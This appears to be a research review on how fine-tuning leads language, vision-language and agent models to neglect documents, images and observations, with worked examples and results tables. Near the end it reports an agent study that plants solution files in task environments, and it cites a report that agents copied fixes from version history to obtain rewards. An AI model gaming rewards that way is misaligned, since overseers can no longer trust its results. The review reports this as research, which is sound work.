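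The reversal is easier to follow with some invented numbers. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, pushes up the right answer's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose attention is split only between context and subject, and the right answer competes with 100 wrong answers that all score zero. In the context-critical example, the context supports the right answer with a strength of 10 and the subject with a strength of 0. In the redundant example, the context's strength is 6 and the subject's is 10. The push on attention is 1 − *p* multiplied by the difference between the two strengths.

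| Attention on context | Example | Score | *p* | 1 − *p* | Push on attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (early) | Context-critical | 2.0 | 0.069 | 0.931 | 9.3 towards context |
| 20% (early) | Redundant | 9.2 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.04 towards subject |
| 90% (late) | Context-critical | 9.0 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.12 towards context |
| 90% (late) | Redundant | 6.4 | 0.858 | 0.142 | 0.57 towards subject |

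Early in training, the push towards the context is more than 200 times as strong as the push towards the subject, but later the push towards the subject is nearly five times as strong as the push towards the context. With equal numbers of both kinds of example, the pushes balance when about 78% of attention is on the context. With nine redundant examples for every context-critical one, they balance at about 61%. At that level, a document that supported a false answer with a strength of 6 would contribute about 3.7 to that answer's score. A memorised answer with a strength of 10 would get about 3.9, so the model would answer from memory.

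The theory does not fully explain the decline. The proof covers two updates at a suitably chosen learning rate, whereas the real models' reliance on documents fell over hundreds of steps. In the numerical example, a series of small updates would raise attention to the balance point and leave it there, so a long decline requires something else to change during training. Goyal and colleagues prove that if *v* can also change, the model starts to memorise the answers to context-critical examples, which makes those examples redundant. But memorising an example's answer mainly helps when the example comes up again, and reliance was already falling during the first pass through the training data.

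They also measured attention in Llama2-7B while tuning it on Alpaca. Average attention to the context rose and then fell, as the theory predicts, but they don't claim a causal link, because information from the context spreads to other tokens in a deep network. The filtering experiments are stronger evidence about real models. Two other remedies suggested by the theory, adding counterfactual examples and training only the weights that set attention, helped with some kinds of conflict but not others.

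### A bias against the user's text

*On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports the problem even without a knowledge conflict. The researchers hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. A model that fails this test has missed the evidence, whereas a model that answers "Kabul" in the earlier example may have processed the passage but relied on its prior knowledge instead.

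In a comparison of eight open models, most of the instruction-tuned versions made more errors than the pretrained ones when the prompt used a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Removing the markers reduced the errors, in some cases to below the pretrained model's level. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recalled 92.1% of the target words with the template and 95.8% without it. The tuned models could still find the target sentence, but less reliably when the text was labeled as the user's.

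The markers also shifted attention from the user's text towards the assistant's. When the researchers increased attention to the user's text in Llama-2-13B-Chat, recall rose to 93.8%, which closed a little under half the gap. Performance on DROP, a test that requires calculations with facts from a passage, fell very slightly. This shift in attention therefore seems to account for part of the problem.

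Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn this bias from training examples they can answer without the user's text. To counter it, the researchers label the examples that do depend on that text. They use a small tuned model to score how much attention each response gives to the user's text, and they count responses above a threshold as context-dependent. Only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular datasets qualified as context-dependent. The researchers added a special token to those instructions before tuning. A user can later add the same token to a prompt to indicate that the answer should come from the supplied text.

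They tried this with nine combinations of three models and three datasets, and reading comprehension on SQuAD improved in all of them, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, gained the most on the hidden-sentence test, where its recall rose from 34% to 70%. Its rating for general chat quality dropped from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. Across the nine combinations, that rating fell in three and rose in six. Wang and colleagues warn that the token may also evoke other traits of the labelled examples, such as their style, especially if there are few examples. The method also requires the user to know when the text should determine the answer.

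### Little-known facts and ignored names

Fine-tuning can also shift a model's attention within a question that has no document. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) studied models that learn to ignore the name of the person or thing a question is about. The mechanism is closely related, although a name in the question isn't evidence in the sense used here. Goyal and colleagues built on this work.

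Suppose a training example asks for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor. A model that knows little about Wallock can still guess "actor", because that is a common answer to questions about occupations. The word "occupation" then predicts the answer better than the name does, so training shifts attention from the name to that word. Ghosal and colleagues prove, again for a one-layer transformer, that such an update reduces attention to the name in every question of the same type, because those questions share the same wording. The model's knowledge about other people remains in its weights but influences its answers less. Training on a well-known fact instead increases attention to the name.

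A test of this in real models used two tuning sets with the same types of question and the same three answers (USA, soccer and actor). One set was about well-known subjects and the other about obscure ones. The test questions all had different answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail. Accuracy was 44.5% after tuning on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after tuning on the obscure ones. On history questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, Mistral-7B scored 68.7% after tuning on the half of the data it knew best and 59.4% after tuning on the other half.

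A later study found the same change in attention in a newer model. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with birth years, universities and other attributes to control which facts Qwen2.5-1.5B had already seen. Tuning on unseen facts reduced the model's attention to names and made it worse at recalling facts it had known. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention and substantially reduced the errors.

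Training on well-known facts helps a model recall what it knows, but may also make it less responsive to a document that contradicts its memory. In the one-layer model of Goyal and colleagues, adding memorised facts without documents increases the push towards the subject and leaves the push towards the context unchanged.

### What happens in later training?

A model's reliance on documents at the end of SFT may not last through DPO and RLVR. In a June 2026 study, Wangsajaya and colleagues examined all three stages in Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on 1,064 conflict questions from Goyal and colleagues, 8,067 from another collection, and 5,490 real-world claims that the models had to check against a document.

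The researchers mainly wanted to know which documents a model follows. For each property of a document, such as its length, they calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a random document that led to a correct answer has a higher value for that property than a random document that led to an incorrect answer. An AUROC of 0.5 means the property makes no difference.

During SFT, all the models became more likely to follow documents that were short, fluent and worded like the question. DPO returned these preferences to roughly their pre-SFT level in Llama-3.2-1B, but strengthened the preference for documents worded like the question in Llama-3.1-8B. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference data. On their 0-to-1 measure of shared wording, preferred answers scored 0.031 higher than rejected ones in the 8B model's data, but only 0.008 higher in the 1B model's.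 This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differed in size and SFT data. RLVR mostly preserved the direction of DPO's changes.

Llama-3.2-1B showed no sign of a large inversion. Throughout SFT and DPO, it gave the document's answer to about 80–90% of the conflict questions. It was right on about half of the real-world claims, compared with 33% for guessing among the three labels. The researchers saved the model only once every 1,000 steps during SFT, so they could have missed an early peak, but a decline to 35% would have been obvious. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't always cause a large fall. The base model, tuning data and scoring all differed from those in the Llama2 experiments, so it isn't clear what made the difference.

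### How far does this apply to present models?

Evidence from newer small models is mixed. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They gave each model a false statement, either as a single sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or in a longer passage with supporting details. The table shows how often the models repeated the false answer.

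| Model | Bare sentence, pretrained | Bare sentence, tuned | Passage, pretrained | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models had become much more resistant to bare assertions but still accepted most of the passages. Some of this resistance may have little to do with reading, because the prompt stated the false fact and then began the same sentence again for the model to finish, which encourages a pretrained model to copy it. Rejecting an unsupported falsehood can also be sensible.

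Pandere and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. Largely the same heads determined whether a model followed the prompt or its memory before and after tuning. Suppressing five of them in the pretrained models cut the rate of following a bare sentence by 31 to 83 percentage points. Tuning had mostly changed the strength of existing parts, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that tuned models can still retrieve text even when they do so less often.

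The largest commercial models follow even a bare sentence. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98–99% of the time. Many of these cases were not true conflicts, since the three models could answer only 46–62% of the questions correctly without the sentence. But they still gave the false answer 97–99% of the time on the one-third of questions with the best-known subjects.

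A model's prior knowledge had more influence once the model had committed to an answer. Jeripity Venkata let each model answer the question first, then presented the false sentence as a new source. On the best-known subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 72% and 71% of the time. The open models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 switched 54% and 43% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash switched 94.5% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that the effect of knowledge conflicts also depends on the task, with little harm when the task requires little knowledge and substantially worse performance when it requires a lot.

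The fall to 35% in Llama2-7B is thus a poor estimate for a current commercial model answering a simple question from one document. Outsiders can't check whether such a model's reliance on documents peaked and then declined during training, because they would need versions saved along the way. Redundant examples probably still do little to train a model to rely on documents. A company that tunes an open model on documents about familiar subjects could therefore weaken that reliance somewhat without seeing any drop in test scores, and it would need to run conflict questions on several saved versions to find out.

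## Why can training on images leave the image unused?

Images can be redundant in training, just as documents can be in instruction tuning. Even when every training example includes an image, a model can learn very little from the images, because training rewards good answers and the model can often improve its answers without using the images. Researchers have found this in both preference training and reinforcement learning, although other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can also make a model use images better.

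### Preferences that the text can explain

In DPO with images, each training example has an image *m*, a question *q*, a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂. The loss, which training tries to lower, is:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*m*, *q*, *y*₁) − *r*(*m*, *q*, *y*₂))

*r*(*m*, *q*, *y*) = β log [*p*(*y* | *m*, *q*) / *p*₀(*y* | *m*, *q*)]

Here *p* is the model in training, *p*₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. β controls how far the model can drift from the frozen copy, and *r* acts as a reward. At the start, *p* equals *p*₀, so both rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the reward of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one.

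Both rewards contain the same image, so the loss compares two answers but never two images. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on the question and the answer, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling affects both answers equally and cancels out. If *s*(*q*, *y*) is β times the logarithm of the factor, what remains is:

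loss = −log σ(*s*(*q*, *y*₁) − *s*(*q*, *y*₂))

The image has disappeared. Any score for the wording that tends to favour the preferred answers will lower the loss.

For example, suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of the pairs. The best reward based on length alone gives the longer answer an advantage of log 4, which lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. If β is 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by 4¹⁰, or about a million, whatever the image shows. Odds of that size are not unusual between two answers of many words each. The model still responds to the image as it did before training, but the image's effect now has to outweigh a constant preference for the longer answer.

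In ordinary preference data, each image comes with its own question and answers, so a model may be able to lower the loss using the text alone. It could not do so if every question came with two images that reversed the preference between the same two answers. A text-only reward that favored the right answer for one image would favor the wrong answer for the other by the same margin, so the average loss could not fall below 0.69.

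Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, express the same problem by splitting the model's preference into two parts:

log *p*(*y*₁ | *m*, *q*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *m*, *q*) = text part + image part

The text part is the preference the model would have from the question alone, and the image part is whatever the image adds. DPO rewards growth in the sum of the two, which can come entirely from the text part. The paper also compared the model's internal representations of 200 images with those of the same images after their key content was masked. The two sets largely overlapped, both in the original LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and in a version tuned with DPO. The model's weak response to the missing content therefore existed before DPO, and DPO did not fix it.

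### Preference training without the images

Even if text alone can lower the loss, training may still use the images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MDPO* by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once with every image removed. They then tested both versions with images on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 0 to 6 and checks them for invented details. The version trained without images scored about the same as the version trained with them, or slightly better.

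Ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the experiment shows that the images added nothing measurable to a small gain. The data did contain useful visual information, since adding a loss term that compares images raised the score to 2.50 on the same pairs. More data did not help ordinary DPO. On a larger model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, ordinary DPO slightly lowered the MMHalBench score and raised the share of answers with invented details from 57% to 65%, although it reduced invented objects on another benchmark.

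Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO may make a model more likely to ignore images. The experiment without images is good evidence that the model learned little from the images, but weaker evidence that it stopped using them. And after ordinary DPO, Bunny did better on questions that contain a false claim about the picture, which a model can catch only by using the picture. Its score rose from 0.83 to 1.50, which is still poor.

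*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) measures image use more directly, by giving a model text and an image that support different answers. Before DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favoured whichever came second, and did so about as strongly in either order. After DPO on 1,834 preference pairs, it followed misleading images less often overall. But its preference for the image weakened only slightly when the image came second, while its preference for the text grew even stronger when the text came second. A drop in errors caused by misleading images can therefore come partly from a general shift towards text.

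### Reinforcement learning with blank diagrams

RLVR doesn't directly reward using the image either, since a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct reading of the diagram. The blind-training experiment by Ye and colleagues compared real diagrams with gray canvases and also included two other conditions.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps of GRPO on 1,288 problems from Geometry3K, a collection of geometry questions with diagrams. The vision encoder, which converts an image into a form the language model can process, stayed frozen. The four conditions differed only in what accompanied each question: the real diagram, a caption, nothing, or a uniform gray canvas. The model had written the captions before this training, without access to the questions.

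The table shows the average gains, in percentage points, from three runs per condition on 601 test problems. The untrained model solved 17.5% of the problems with diagrams and 6.8% without images.

| Training input | Gain with diagrams at test | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain without images at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | +23.8 | 100% | +3.6 |
| Captions | +17.1 | 72% | +3.7 |
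| No image | +13.7 | 57% | +4.4 |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 | 52% | +3.2 |

A model that never received a diagram in training thus achieved more than half of the improvement. Real diagrams still helped, since the worst of the three runs with them gained more (22.3 points) than the best run without any visual information (15.0 points).

Blind training recovered 78% of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain, or 116 of 149 extra correct answers. Each 7B condition had only one run, and the 95% interval for this share (64% to 92%) covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

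Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly masked every image in a set of physics training problems in *SeePhys Pro*, and found that reinforcement learning still raised accuracy on tests with the images intact. They also deleted parts of the training text and varied the share of masked images. They conclude from these controls that the gains probably came from the remaining text, familiar problem templates and statistical patterns in the dataset.

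Their benchmark shows why such gains may not help a model read diagrams. It presents each of 1,000 physics problems in four forms that gradually move the same information from the text into the image. Across 15 models, average accuracy dropped from 49.2% with text alone to 35.8% with everything in the image. The biggest drop, 7.4 points, came when values and labels moved from the text into the diagram. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.4% to 53.0%, while high-school students did about equally well with both forms. Blind training did not reliably close this gap.

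### Why do these models still need the image?

A model can improve when trained without diagrams, yet lose most of that improvement when the diagrams are missing from the test. Both results make sense if solving a problem takes two skills, reading the diagram and working out the answer.

Suppose the untrained model reads 60% of diagrams correctly and solves 29% of the problems whose diagrams it has read correctly. It then gets about 17.5% right overall. If blind training raises the solving rate to 50% and leaves the reading rate unchanged, the total becomes 30%, which matches the result for gray canvases. Without a diagram at test time, the model has nothing to read, so its better problem solving helps little. The 60% and 29% are invented, and the real skills may not be so separate.

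Blind training can improve the second skill because some attempts earn a reward by chance or from clues in the question's wording. If the model had a 9% chance of success on every question, about 38% of groups of five attempts would contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO could then strengthen whatever distinguished the successful attempts, such as a sensible choice of formula. In practice the chance varies between questions, which makes mixed groups less common.

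Ye and colleagues also used pair accuracy to check which visual skills had changed. In one test, the model had to give the value of a point marked in a plot. The 3B model's score on this test rose by 14.3 points after training on real diagrams and by 13.8 after training on gray canvases. In another test, the model had to find a named point, which they call grounding, before reading its coordinate. This score barely changed with real diagrams (+1.8 points) and fell by 2.8 points with gray canvases. Training on diagrams improved a skill that also improved without them, and did little for the model's ability to find things in an image.

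### When longer training damages grounding

In two longer runs, grounding got worse even though every training problem came with its real diagram. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 400 steps on the full version of Geometry3K, and this time let the vision encoder change. The table shows accuracy on the geometry test and on the 600 grounding pairs.

| Step | Geometry, run 1 | Geometry, run 2 | Grounding, run 1 | Grounding, run 2 |
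|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

By the end of training, the model solved about two and a half times as many geometry problems as before, but was worse at finding named points. Ye and colleagues call this grounding corrosion. The model's final scores for finding them were 4.8 and 4.2 points below the untrained model's, a modest loss but too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs.

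A developer who kept the version with the best geometry score would have stopped at step 200, when grounding was not clearly below its starting level. Someone who compared only steps 100 and 400 of the first run would have seen almost no change in the geometry score, a net gain of three correct answers, even though 137 of the 601 answers had switched between right and wrong.

The cause of the decline is uncertain. Compared with the 100-step experiments, these runs lasted longer, used a trainable encoder and unfiltered problems, and added a reward for correct formatting. Any of these changes, or a combination, could be responsible.

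A lower grounding score also doesn't show that the model ignores the image, since misreading the image lowers it too. The best clue comes from the three 3B models trained on gray canvases. Each had lost 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model could solve. All three lost the same 39 pairs and gave identical wrong answers on them. The most common error was to answer 1 when the correct coordinate was −1, and many of the others were off by one or had the wrong sign. These errors look more like misreadings of the plot than answers given without it. Models trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes, so blank images were not the only possible cause.

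### Evidence that reinforcement learning improves the use of images

Ye and colleagues found a small improvement in grounding with the 7B model. Training on real geometry diagrams raised the grounding score by 3.5 points from 76.8%, and by 3.8 points on a second, newly generated set of pairs. Training on gray canvases raised the scores by 1.2 and 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The larger model therefore seems to have learned something about finding points from real images, even though blind training recovered most of its gain in geometry.

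Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found larger improvements in a different setting in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to act in four simulated environments over several turns. In FrozenLake, for example, where the agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes, its success rate rose from 16% to 78%. They also asked the model simple questions about single images, such as how many holes a map contains. Accuracy on these questions rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 percentage points. SFT on 2,400 expert demonstrations per environment did not improve this accuracy.

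To locate the change, they trained probes to predict the correct answers from the model's internal activations. Probes on the vision encoder's output stayed about as accurate throughout training. In the middle of the language model, probe accuracy rose from 81% to 92% in FrozenLake and from 48% to 64% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Apparently, the language model was making better use of encoder output that was no more informative than before.

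Attention shifted slightly in the same direction. On a scale where 1 is the average attention per token, attention to image tokens rose from 0.340 to 0.358, and attention to text tokens fell from 2.70 to 2.66. Measuring attention doesn't show whether it affects the answers, so Zhang and colleagues increased attention to the image in the untrained model. Accuracy rose by 5 points in FrozenLake and by 1 to 3 points in the other environments, while increasing attention to the text lowered accuracy in three of the four environments. This is evidence that attention affects accuracy, but the effects are small. If the FrozenLake test had 180 images, as the reported percentages suggest, the 5-point gain is nine images.

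The study did not train a version of the model on blank screens. Such a version could hardly learn to avoid randomly placed holes, so the images probably did matter for the reward. But the model might have become better at answering short questions about images for reasons that don't depend on seeing the images in training, and the blank-screen version would have shown how much of the gain those reasons explain.

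### Do vision and reasoning improve together?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, compared successive versions of models from three public training recipes. Average scores on four visual reasoning benchmarks rose from the base model to the SFT version, and again after reinforcement learning. The researchers then measured three abilities separately:

- **Vision** is the percentage of general questions that the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image.
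- **Vision-to-reasoning alignment** is the percentage of maths questions that it answers correctly both with the image and with a written description in its place.
- **Reasoning** is accuracy on maths problems that have no image.

The table shows how each score changed between SFT and reinforcement learning. All three recipes started from the same base model, which scored 38, 46 and 63.

| Recipe | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
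|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Only vision-to-reasoning alignment improved clearly in all three recipes. Vision got worse in two of them while the benchmark averages rose, which is further evidence that a better score on visual problems doesn't necessarily mean better vision.

However, the vision score excludes every question the model can answer with a black image, so it falls when the model gets better at guessing. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly with images and 20 of those without, for a score of 40. If training teaches it to guess ten more of the 60 without images, the score drops to 30, although the model may read images just as well as before. The five-point drops may therefore reflect better guessing, worse vision or both.

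Li and colleagues also found that attention from the model's written reasoning tokens to the image increased after reinforcement learning, mainly in the later layers. When they copied the middle and late layers from the final model into the SFT version, alignment rose by 3 to 5 points and reasoning by 1 to 4. Vision fell by 5 and 7 points in two recipes and rose by 2 in the other. These layers seem to contain part of what the model learned about reasoning from images, but copying them did not consistently improve vision.

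They also argue that changes to the late layers are necessary for the gains, but their own results don't support this well. In a separate experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning raised alignment from 21 to 29 and reasoning from 26 to 34. With the late layers frozen, the scores still reached 27 and 34, so most of the improvement remained.

### What would reconcile these results?

The training task probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang et al. and Ye et al. both trained 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO, but a model needs the image far more to cross a grid of holes than to earn some reward on Geometry3K. The best evidence comes from Ye et al., who also trained a model on plots it had to read to earn the reward. On that task, blind training recovered essentially none of the gain in finding the right point.

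The tests also differed in how closely they matched the training. Zhang and colleagues asked about holes in the same kind of map that the agent had learned to cross. Ye and colleagues trained their model on geometry diagrams and tested it on coordinate plots, so it could have become better at reading triangles without becoming better at finding points. Testing each model on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image would show how far the improvement extends.

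Model size may matter too. After 100 steps on Geometry3K, grounding improved slightly in the 7B model but not measurably in the 3B model. A larger model may have more spare capacity to improve how it reads images while it learns to solve problems, but a single 7B run is too little evidence to show this. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model improved in Zhang and colleagues' environments.

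The role of the vision encoder is the least certain. The 7B model improved its grounding with a frozen encoder, so a model can get better at using images without changing the encoder. The long runs that damaged grounding used a trainable encoder, and 400 steps of training on a small set of geometry problems could plausibly have made it worse at representing other images. Repeating those runs with the encoder frozen and everything else unchanged would test this.

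## Do agents trained on recorded examples act on what they observe?

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps. It takes an action, such as running a command or moving a robot arm, observes the result, and chooses the next action. Developers often train agents by imitation, which is SFT on recordings of an expert, either a person or another model. If the expert usually does the same things in the same order, an agent can reproduce most of the recorded actions without using the observations in between. Unlike a model that answers single questions, an agent determines what it observes next through its actions, so a habit that fits the recordings may fail once the agent is acting on its own.

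### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road the first network brakes only when the light is already on, because it learned to treat the light as a cause of braking rather than an effect.

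This error can look small during training. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames at a time, and the brake light lags one frame behind the pedal. A network that copies the light is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after the stop ends. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never brakes.

Testing on held-out recordings doesn't catch the problem, because the brake light predicts braking there too. When de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action on the screen of the video game Pong, the imitator predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower in the game. They also cite a driving experiment in which a network given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it. When driving, the network given the path covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many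 collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

The driving network does use its observations, but it relies on the light and ignores the pedestrian. Researchers disagree about what to call this. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) cite one paper that attributes it to a mismatch between training and deployment instead of causal confusion. They regard it as a continuing hazard of imitation under either name, because each fix has worked only for its own case.

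### Training on actions alone

Recordings of language agents contain actions and observations, but standard SFT trains the model to predict only the actions. *ACC* (2026), a paper on training with long agent recordings, calls this a supervision blind spot. An observation affects training mainly through the next action, so training puts little weight on a detail that matters only for the final answer.

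Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions. After training on the actions alone, the models were worse at predicting the terminal's output than before fine-tuning. Training on the output as well prevented this decline.

The difference did not immediately improve the agents' scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the 4B model solved 4.5% of tasks after action-only training and 4.4% after training on both. The 8B model solved 9.2% and 7.9%, respectively. A benefit appeared only after further reinforcement learning, and for the 8B model only when it had several attempts at each task. Predicting an observation is a different skill from responding to one, so this is indirect evidence about whether agents use what they see.

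### Leaving the solution in plain sight

A more direct test is to put something useful where the agent can find it and see whether the agent uses it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by placing a complete solution to the task in the agent's working environment, a method called solution injection. For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, they added a file called solution.sh to the working directory. For AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs through simulated apps, they added a command that, according to its documentation, "returns the complete solution to this task".

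They count a discovery when the solution's name or description appears in a command's output, and an interaction when the agent then refers to the solution in a command, for example to open or run it. Each agent had ten attempts per task. From these they estimated the chance of at least one interaction in *k* attempts:

interaction@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

*n* is the number of attempts, *c* is the number with an interaction, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If an agent used the solution in two of ten attempts, interaction@1 is 20% and interaction@5 is 78%. Discovery@*k* is calculated the same way.

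The table gives both rates for a single attempt. The Command A model had SFT on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark | Model | Found the solution | Used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
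| SWE-Bench | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% |

The Terminal-Bench figures are more surprising, since the prompt included an instruction to investigate every discovered file before starting the task. Still, the paper's conclusion that agents ignore discovered solutions in most runs is overstated, because GLM-4.7 and Command A used the file in about 63% of the Terminal-Bench runs in which they found it.

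Giving gpt-oss-120b a dedicated file editor in addition to the command line reduced its use of the solution on SWE-Bench from 17.4% to 11.3% in one agent framework and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing before they have looked around. The editor also raised success on the ordinary benchmark, so an agent can get better at its usual work while responding less to surprises.

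More reasoning helped on two of the benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench runs that found the file, gpt-oss-120b used it 18% of the time with a low reasoning budget, 37% with a medium one and 46% with a high one. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every budget.

### Would using the file be cheating?

An agent might sensibly leave solution.sh alone because copying an answer looks like cheating, or because an unexplained script could be a trap. To check for such reasons, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each discovery. It found no case in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 rejected the solution as suspicious, and in at most 4.9% of cases the agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the unused solutions went unmentioned. But agents may not write down all their reasons, and in 45% of the gpt-oss-120b cases on Terminal-Bench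 the agent mentioned the solution and moved on without explanation.

Changing the file's name better tests whether agents were avoiding an answer key. If they were, they should open the file more often when it has an innocent name. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution 37.1% of the time when the file was called solution.sh and 37.5% when it was called README.md, the usual name for documentation. On SWE-Bench, agents responded even to a file named SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md only 7% of the time.

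The researchers also put the solution directly in the task prompt. Success on Terminal-Bench rose from 44.5% with no solution available to 76.3%, so gpt-oss-120b could usually follow the solution. This doesn't settle the question of cheating, because a solution supplied by the user comes with permission to use it. In another test, a message appeared when the agent first encountered the file, asking it to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant. The message avoided the permission problem because it didn't point to the file or approve its use, and interaction with the file still rose from 37.1% to 53.3%.

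Language agents are generally willing to take answers. *Maco-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, reports that models retrieved fixes from a project's version history and copied existing implementations to obtain rewards. Reluctance to cheat therefore probably explains little of the neglect on Terminal-Bench. The evidence for this is weaker on AppWorld, where agents used the solution least, because the tests with file names and prompts didn't cover that benchmark.

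### Narrow and broad training

Engländer and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning contributes to agents' neglect of what they observe. They trained one version of Command A on a broad range of terminal tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks, then compared the two on AppWorld. For each training task, gpt-oss-120b made five attempts, and the researchers kept only the shortest successful one. This selection probably removed many recordings in which the agent looked around or changed its plan.

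| AppWorld with the solution available | Broad training | AppWorld training |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Success at least once in ten | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Used the solution in one attempt | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Used the solution at least once in ten | 41.5% | 26.9% |

The narrowly trained model did better on a single attempt but used the solution less. The difference in use over ten attempts held across three training runs of each kind, with use ranging from 21% to 33% after narrow training and from 37% to 47% after broad training. The drop in success over ten attempts is much less certain. Another table in the paper gives the lower success rate as 66.7%, and the percentages imply a test of 57 tasks, so the difference is only one or two tasks.

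This comparison is between two fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show how either changed during training. Comparing the model before and after training would have meant little, because without task-specific training it solved only 0.2% of AppWorld tasks. Training on tasks like a benchmark's doesn't always make a model use the solution less. On SWE-Bench, a version trained on similar software tasks used it 21.5% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the version trained on terminal tasks.

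Engländer and colleagues suggest that the recordings are too predictable. In a successful run, the tool outputs nearly always match the expert's plan, so the agent learns to look for particular information and overlook everything else. They tried three remedies: selecting recordings with an inquisitive first turn, removing and restoring files partway through, and inserting bad turns from which the agent had to recover. None increased use of the solution.

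### Answering from the wrong file

An agent can do its job without an injected solution, but agents also neglect material that the task depends on. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents in public service scenarios, found that agents given an explicit task produced the requested output in 86% of runs but read the underlying records in only 50%. These agents often never opened the evidence, which is different from reading it and ignoring it.

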